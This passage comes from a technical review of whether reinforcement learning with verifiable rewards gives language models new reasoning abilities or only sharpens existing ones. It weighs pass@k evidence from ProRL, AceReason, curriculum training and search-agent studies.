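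This is the clearest case so far of RLVR creating a method, but two features of the design weaken the evidence. The hard problems are hard only because of the 256-token limit, and with a longer limit the pretrained model might have solved many of them in the ordinary way. The reward also depended only on the format and the final symbol, not on whether each step was legal, so a model could invent a false step and guess the symbol with a one-in-20 chance of being right. Illegal steps became rare under RLVR, but some successes may still contain them.

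Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on simplifying logic circuits. They gave the logic gates meaningless names and used SFT to teach the model to remove one gate at a time. After RLVR, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four levels beyond the token limit, within 16 attempts. The SFT model rarely solved any of these in 1,024 attempts. RLVR also led the model to replace "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X, a simplification that neither SFT nor the reward had required. It applied this correctly in 7 of 9 circuits. Since Y exclusive-or Y is always false, this is standard Boolean algebra, which was surely in Qwen3's pretraining data under the usual names. The new names make recall harder but don't rule it out.

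### Skills that reinforcement learning did not supply

*OMEGA* (2025) tested generalisation in mathematics with generated problems, with much less encouraging results. RLVR on single skills often raised accuracy above 69%, but models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a different strategy from those practised.

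The failure to combine skills matches the result from Yuan's team, whose model learned almost nothing about nesting from practising single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that practice on combined tasks improved the single skills, but practice on single skills wasn't reliably enough for combined tasks. The near-zero scores on new strategies are harder to explain. Abdulsalam's model did find new strategies, but its training problems rewarded shorter solutions, and each macro was a small change to something it already did. If a model's old method can solve all its practice problems, training doesn't push it to find another.

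Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, argues that some skills belong in pretraining because they can be hard to add later. The paper tests 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters, most of them pretrained on a trillion tokens of quality-filtered web text, including text rewritten by language models. One test gives three people's birth years, states that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks a question that requires linking two of these statements. Guessing is right a third of the time, and no model reliably beat that. The largest Transformers reached about 50% when the statements stood alone, but most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of other text surrounded them. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple examples of such reasoning early in pretraining, rather than leaving them for mid-training or post-training.

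The results show that a model can read a trillion tokens without learning a very simple form of reasoning, which is evidence against the idea that pretraining supplies nearly every skill. They are weaker evidence about how hard it would be to add the skill afterwards, because Allen-Zhu measured the models before any post-training. In the earlier experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, fine-tuning roughly doubled Llama-3's accuracy on two-step questions about news in the prompt, but Llama-3 had read far more text than Allen-Zhu's models and may already have had part of the skill.

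### From invented tasks to real ones

The invented tasks are much simpler than real ones in that their designers know every skill required and can tell exactly which step a model lacks. A mathematical proof can be split into steps in many ways, and nobody can list everything a model needs to write it. Qu and Yuan's team both name this as a limit of their work. Real pretraining data is also full of multi-step solutions, so a large base model rarely starts as Qu's models do, having mastered each step but seen no examples of how to combine them.

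Figures such as the 1% of pretraining data or the 11 to 14 operations therefore probably don't carry over to larger models. The need for at least some successful attempts should carry over, because it comes from the algorithm, not the task. It applies to any model that learns only from its own attempts and is rewarded only for complete solutions. Training can avoid this requirement by using hints, partial rewards or solutions from a stronger model.

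There is some evidence from more realistic problems that practice on combinations helps. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first, and used them for RLVR. It then tested models on chains of three. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over eight attempts, compared with RLVR on the original single problems:

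| Model size (parameters) | RLVR on single problems | RLVR including pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3 | 69.4 |
| 8 billion | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| 14 billion | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| 30 billion | 58.5 | 78.4 |

The smallest model's rise from 40% to 69% on chains could come from a new ability to handle chains or from better reliability on each part. If the three parts succeed or fail independently, a rise from 74% to 89% on each would be enough to produce it. Pass@k on the same chains would help to separate the two explanations, as it did for Yuan's team.

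Some forms of combination also seem harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown and drew each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. The gains from RLVR carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to tree shapes not seen in training. The models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and still failed on some deep shapes after training. Problems with the same number of steps can therefore differ a good deal in difficulty, so a model's success on long chains of one kind is weak evidence about long chains of another.

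## Longer, harder and tool-using reinforcement learning

On invented tasks, RLVR sometimes gave models abilities that their earlier training had not. Several groups claim the same for real models they trained for longer, on harder problems or with tools. Checking such a claim requires seeing whether the trained model still outperforms the starting model when both get many attempts at each problem, and how many attempts the starting model was allowed.

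The number of attempts matters because a run of failures only puts a limit on how good a model can be. If a model fails a problem n times in a row, then with 95% confidence its chance of success per attempt is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For the budgets that researchers commonly use, the limits are:

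| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 0.04% |

Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail all 16 nearly 20% of the time.

### ProRL

ProRL, from NVIDIA, is the best-known attempt to run reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. The original paper's title claims that this "expands reasoning boundaries". *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of the same series of models. The training started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and used 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. It took about 16,000 GPU-hours, or three weeks on 32 GPUs,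 in eight successive runs.

Long runs tend to fail through entropy collapse. The model soon puts almost all its probability on a narrow set of answers, its 16 attempts at a problem come out nearly the same, and GRPO has nothing left to compare. Liu and colleagues used several measures against this:

- They sampled the attempts at a high temperature of 1.2.
- They let each update raise the probability of a token by more than it could lower it (up to 40%, against 20%), which helps unlikely tokens.
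- They skipped problems that the model always or never solved.
- They added a small KL penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, and from time to time replaced that copy with a more recent one.

The last measure bears on whether post-training elicits or adds capability, because each reset of the reference lets the model drift further from its starting point than a fixed reference would.

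On single attempts, the trained model beat its starting model by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The puzzle figure overstates the gain in reasoning because the starting model kept putting its answers in a box when the prompt asked for tags. This formatting error made it score badly even on simple arithmetic, and training fixed it easily. On some harder kinds of puzzle, the trained model often made no meaningful progress, which Liu and colleagues attributed to missing skills or background knowledge.

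These are all single-attempt scores, so they can't show whether training elicited an ability or created it. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Invisible Leash?* by giving both models many attempts at the same questions and checking which model found at least one correct answer to each. Each model had 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics, up to 16,384 on logic puzzles and 1,024 or 2,048 elsewhere. Four of the researchers had also worked on the original ProRL paper.

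The starting model solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions. ProRL's second version solved 48 questions that the starting model had failed, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Luck in the sampling can't explain this difference, because two equally able models would have about as many gains as losses. The first version gained 36 and lost 163, so the second had 12 more gains and 12 more losses.

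The results for individual puzzles show several patterns:

| Puzzle | Attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Leg counting | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Leg counting | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

Graph colouring, in which connected points must get different colours, is a clear case of elicitation. Training raised the score from 12% to 96%, but the starting model could already solve every puzzle. On leg counting, training made the model more reliable but narrower. On three other tasks, including graph colouring with 20 points, ProRL's first version kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts. These three tasks are the study's best evidence that long training made new problems solvable.

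Wu and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes models more reliable on some problems they could already solve but makes them lose access to others. With thousands of attempts per problem, however, the test is open to two objections. The first is that lucky guesses become common. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems with 8,192 attempts and ProRL's first version solved 83.3%, but blind guessing would solve almost all of them. Wu and colleagues also found that the final answers of some trained models became less varied, and a model that gives fewer different answers makes fewer lucky guesses. This may explain some of the 175 losses, though guessing can't explain losses in programming.

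The other objection is that allowing so many attempts makes the standard for what the starting model could already do very lenient. If the starting model solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts and the trained model solves it once in two, Wu and colleagues count it as a problem both can solve. Under Todd Zhou's threshold of about one success in 500, the starting model could not solve it, and training created the ability.

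ProRL also can't isolate what pretraining contributed, because its starting model had already learned from R1's solutions. Even if the models before and after reinforcement learning performed identically at large k, that would only show that reinforcement learning added nothing beyond the combined effects of pretraining and distillation.

### Larger distilled models

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, make the same claim for larger models. They took two models distilled from R1, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and trained them first on about 49,000 mathematics problems and then on 8,520 programming problems. Late in the mathematics stage, they dropped every problem that the model solved in more than 6 of 16 attempts, so that it worked only on those it found hard. These are the single-attempt scores, in percent, before and after the mathematics stage alone:

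| Model | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 39.0 → 53.6 | 37.6 → 44.4 |
| 14 billion parameters | 50.2 → 67.4 | 53.1 → 58.9 |

Training on mathematics problems improved the models' programming on every topic, not just the mathematical ones. The models probably became better at using what they already knew, for example by checking their work or following a plan to the end, since mathematics problems are very unlikely to have taught them algorithms or a programming language.

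The paper nevertheless concludes that reinforcement learning also enabled the models to solve "previously unsolvable" problems, because their lead held from 64 attempts up to 1,024. Using 1,024 attempts is a much better test than using 16, since the starting model's success rate on a problem it failed 1,024 times would be below about 0.3%.

Wu and colleagues tested the same models on a broader set of questions, along with two others. This table gives the number of questions in each group:

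| Trained model | Both solved | Only the trained model | Only the starting model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceReason, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row. The 7-billion-parameter AceReason model still gained 23 questions outside mathematics, though it lost 47. The two papers don't strictly contradict each other. In the broader set, Wu and colleagues pool programming with factual quiz questions, on which better reasoning can't help much, so a gain on programming alone could fail to show up in the total.

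Wu and colleagues also show that a small gain from RLVR doesn't mean the model had nothing left to learn. They trained copies of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics dataset, one with SFT on worked solutions and the other with DAPO. On the Minerva set of quantitative problems, DAPO scored higher after one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but SFT scored higher after 256 (66.9% to 55.2%). Across six benchmarks, SFT never reduced the number of problems the model could solve, while DAPO reduced it on four and raised it on the other two, AIME 2024 and 2025.

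### Problems that no attempt solves

Since GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all the attempts in a group fail, Cai and colleagues calculate how often a group is useful. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains at least one success and one failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 99% for p = 0.5, 7.7% for p = 0.01 and 0.8% for p = 0.001. The model would have to be trained on the hardest of these problems about 125 times to get one useful comparison between a success and a failure, and training rarely lasts that long.

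Their remedy is a curriculum of three rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The model attempts every training problem 256 times. Problems that it solves only after more than 32 attempts count as "frontier", and those it never solves as "beyond".
2. A stronger model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems from these two groups, choosing those closest to the model's reach. The model trains on the solutions with SFT.
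3. The model trains with GRPO on a range of problems that is as hard as possible but still contains enough that it sometimes solves.

The idea is that a few worked solutions raise p from almost zero to a small value, which reinforcement learning can then increase. Cai and colleagues applied this curriculum to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It raised average pass@256 over two AIME exams and MATH-500 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem, the curriculum turned 226 into successes. It also turned about 38 successes into failures.

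These are some of the pass@256 scores, in percent:

| Model and test | Starting model | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 52.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 73.6 | 55.4 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 12.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 |

Some of the starting scores look much too low, which weakens what would otherwise be strong evidence from the gain at 256 attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* measured Qwen3-8B at 20.8% on AIME 2025 with a single attempt, but here a model of the same name reached only 12.2% with 256 attempts, less than 256 blind guesses would be expected to score. The starting model distilled from R1 solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 on one attempt. Something in the set-up, perhaps the prompt or a limit on answer length, seems to have held these models back, and training may have taught them mainly to cope with it. The single-attempt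 scores are also inconsistent. One table gives Qwen2.5-7B 63.9% on MATH-500 after the curriculum, while another gives 46.1% and lists 63.9% as the score for two attempts.

The training records suggest a modest effect on out-of-reach problems, at least for one model. At the start, Qwen2.5-7B failed all 256 attempts on only 61 of its 1,948 training problems. After three rounds, 21 of these were within reach, but 11 others no longer were. Over the same period, the number of problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 24 to 736.

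The curriculum is also partly distillation. The teacher's solutions come from outside the model, where Li and Liu would expect a new capability to come from. But no model trained on more than about 100 of them, too few to cover the mathematics in the tests. The teacher was told to include a check halfway through and a second approach to each problem, so the solutions may have taught working habits, as the 817 LIMO examples seem to have done. Cai and colleagues didn't test a model that received only the SFT, or one that trained on solutions to easier problems, so they can't say how much the choice of problems contributed.

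### Reinforcement learning on unfinished base models

Most of the starting models in the ProRL, AceReason and curriculum experiments had already received some post-training. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, suspected that this earlier post-training explains why RLVR seems only to sharpen. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy with RLVR alone, SFT on one worked solution per problem, or SFT followed by RLVR.

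After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct RLVR raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose. When SFT came first, it raised pass@32 a good deal, and the RLVR that followed raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that RLVR by itself expands what a model can do, and that sharpening appears only when SFT comes first.

Another interpretation fits the results at least as well. RLVR may seem to expand or to sharpen a model's capability depending on whether one measures from the pretrained model or from the SFT model. From 10 billion tokens of pretraining onwards, direct RLVR and SFT followed by RLVR reached about the same pass@1 and pass@32. In the second case, SFT had already produced the large gain in pass@32, so RLVR had little left to add.

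Earlier SFT also cannot be the general cause of sharpening. Yue and colleagues ran most of their mathematics comparisons on base models that went straight to RLVR, and the base models still overtook the trained ones after tens or hundreds of attempts. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, by which point the base models in Yue's comparisons had often not yet caught up. Bansal and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes rare answers even rarer. A problem that their model failed 32 times could have a success rate of nearly 9%, so the rise in pass@32 may only reflect better reliability on problems that the model could already sometimes solve.

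Some of their other results favour the view that RLVR depends on what pretraining supplied. Copies with a higher pass@k before RLVR also had a higher pass@k afterwards. On the harder MATH problems, direct RLVR did worse than SFT. Adding 10 billion tokens heavy in mathematics and reasoning to pretraining made the gain from RLVR much larger, and RLVR then matched SFT. A model four times the size started from a higher score but gained no more from RLVR. With about 23 worked solutions per problem instead of one, SFT alone beat direct RLVR on pass@32, so the model could still learn things from worked solutions that it didn't find for itself.

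RLVR's one clear advantage was that it left scores on six tests unrelated to mathematics almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average.

### Agents that search for information

An AI agent works in rounds, in each of which it calls a tool, such as a search engine, reads the result and decides what to do next. Ordinary pass@k doesn't account for the number of rounds in each attempt. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first search for the director's name and then search for that person's nationality. If it may search only once per attempt, extra attempts won't help unless it already knows or guesses the answer.

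Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measure PASS@(k, T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use the tool for up to T rounds. At T = 0 this is ordinary pass@k. They call it expansion when the trained agent solves a problem that the starting agent can't solve in any number of attempts, and efficiency when both can solve it but the trained agent succeeds more often on a single attempt. By this definition, expansion would almost never occur, because a language model gives nearly every answer some probability. In practice, they count a problem as unsolvable after 64 failed attempts, so the true success rate could still be as high as 4.6%.

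They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, on 200 questions that required searching a small set of paragraphs. One copy learned by SFT from expert examples and the other by GRPO from its own attempts. "Comparison" questions need two separate searches, and "bridge" questions need a second search that depends on the first. The first three columns give the number of problems, out of 100, that the agent solved at least once in 64 attempts with up to five rounds of searching.

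| Test | Starting model | After SFT | After GRPO | GRPO gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (no tool, no training) | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 / 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 / 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 / 1 |

On bridge questions, the GRPO-trained model's lead over the starting model grew with the number of attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning "meaningfully teaches new capabilities" when a task needs several dependent steps.

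The evidence for that is thin. If each of the six problems on which the results differed were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22% of the time. In mathematics, which GRPO did not train, the results still differed on six problems, three in each direction. The gap between GRPO and SFT is more convincing. GRPO solved nine bridge questions that SFT failed and failed only one that SFT solved, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. But this shows that copying 200 expert examples narrowed the agent, not that GRPO widened it. The SFT agent tried about 15 different search sequences per question on average, compared with 40 for the starting model.

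After GRPO, the agent also did slightly worse on a single attempt at bridge questions (33.5% against 36.3%) and tried more distinct sequences per question than the starting model, about 46. An agent that varies its attempts more will usually do worse on one attempt and better over 64. Raising the temperature could produce much the same pattern without any training, and this would be easy to test. Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement to reweighting, in which GRPO favoured search strategies that the starting model already used and that more often led to a right answer. GRPO didn't lead the agent to search more deeply, since both agents stopped benefiting from further search after two rounds. By Li and Liu's standard, that is elicitation, unless the favoured strategies were so rare before training that nobody could have found them.

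*KARL* (2026), from Databricks' AI research group, describes a much larger agent for searching company documents. The developers started from the open model GLM 4.5 Air and gave it one tool, which finds passages by meaning. They had agents explore collections of documents and write questions from what they found, then trained the model on questions that asked it either to find one thing that meets several conditions or to combine medical findings into a report. They also trained how the agent summarises its own history when it runs out of room.

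The agent improved on both styles of task and on four others that it hadn't practised, such as finding figures in long financial reports and answering from software documentation. With three attempts in parallel it did better than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on the developers' own set of tests, and with ten it matched Opus 4.6. *KARL* argues that this kind of training goes beyond sharpening. Improvement on unpractised tasks shows that the agent didn't just memorise answers, but elicitation could also produce it. GLM 4.5 Air may already have known how to search patiently but done so only occasionally, in which case training it to do so consistently would help on all six tasks.

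Agents take many steps, so each attempt uses a lot of compute, and researchers are likely to give the starting model only a few. A trained agent that does better in two attempts than its starting model does in 16 may not have gained a new capability, because the starting model may already have been able to do the task. Suppose the starting model solves a task one time in ten. It then has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If training raises the single-attempt rate to 60%, the trained agent has an 84% chance of solving it in two.

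Many of these tasks also have no single right answer. *KARL* scores a medical report by how many of the required facts it contains. A trained agent might include all seven required facts when its starting model never included more than six. Whether that counts as a new capability depends on the score required to solve the task, as well as on the number of attempts allowed.

### From open models to the largest systems

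Most of these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to the largest commercial systems, as Bansal and colleagues say of their own work. One obstacle is that the tests become too easy for stronger models. The 14-billion-parameter starting models that Wu and colleagues tested left only 107 and 128 of 1,547 mathematics questions unsolved after thousands of attempts, and some of those questions may have faulty answer keys. A stronger model would leave fewer. RLVR has little room to improve results on such a test, even if it adds capability elsewhere, so a flat pass@k curve for a strong model would be weak evidence of elicitation. To detect added capability, researchers would need problems that the starting model rarely or never solves and whose answers cannot be guessed.

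Training may also differ in kind. ProRL and AceReason drew on tens of thousands of problems from existing collections. For the 7- and 14-billion-parameter AceReason models, Chen, Yang and colleagues removed the mathematics problems that R1 couldn't solve, judging them probably faulty. A developer with harder problems, more attempts per problem and partial rewards for long tasks gives rare successes more chances to occur. Longer training by itself may not be enough. Wu and colleagues found that coverage of AIME 2025 and Minerva rose partway through one training run but ended lower than it started.

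Outsiders can learn a base model's pass@k only if its developer releases the weights or publishes the scores. OpenAI published scores for GPT-4 before and after RLHF, but these were for multiple-choice exams and didn't show how often the base model would succeed over many tries. For a reasoning model, a useful comparison would need the base model's pass@k on hard problems that appeared after its pretraining ended, with a suitable prompt and a check on the reasoning. It would also need the same figures after mid-training.
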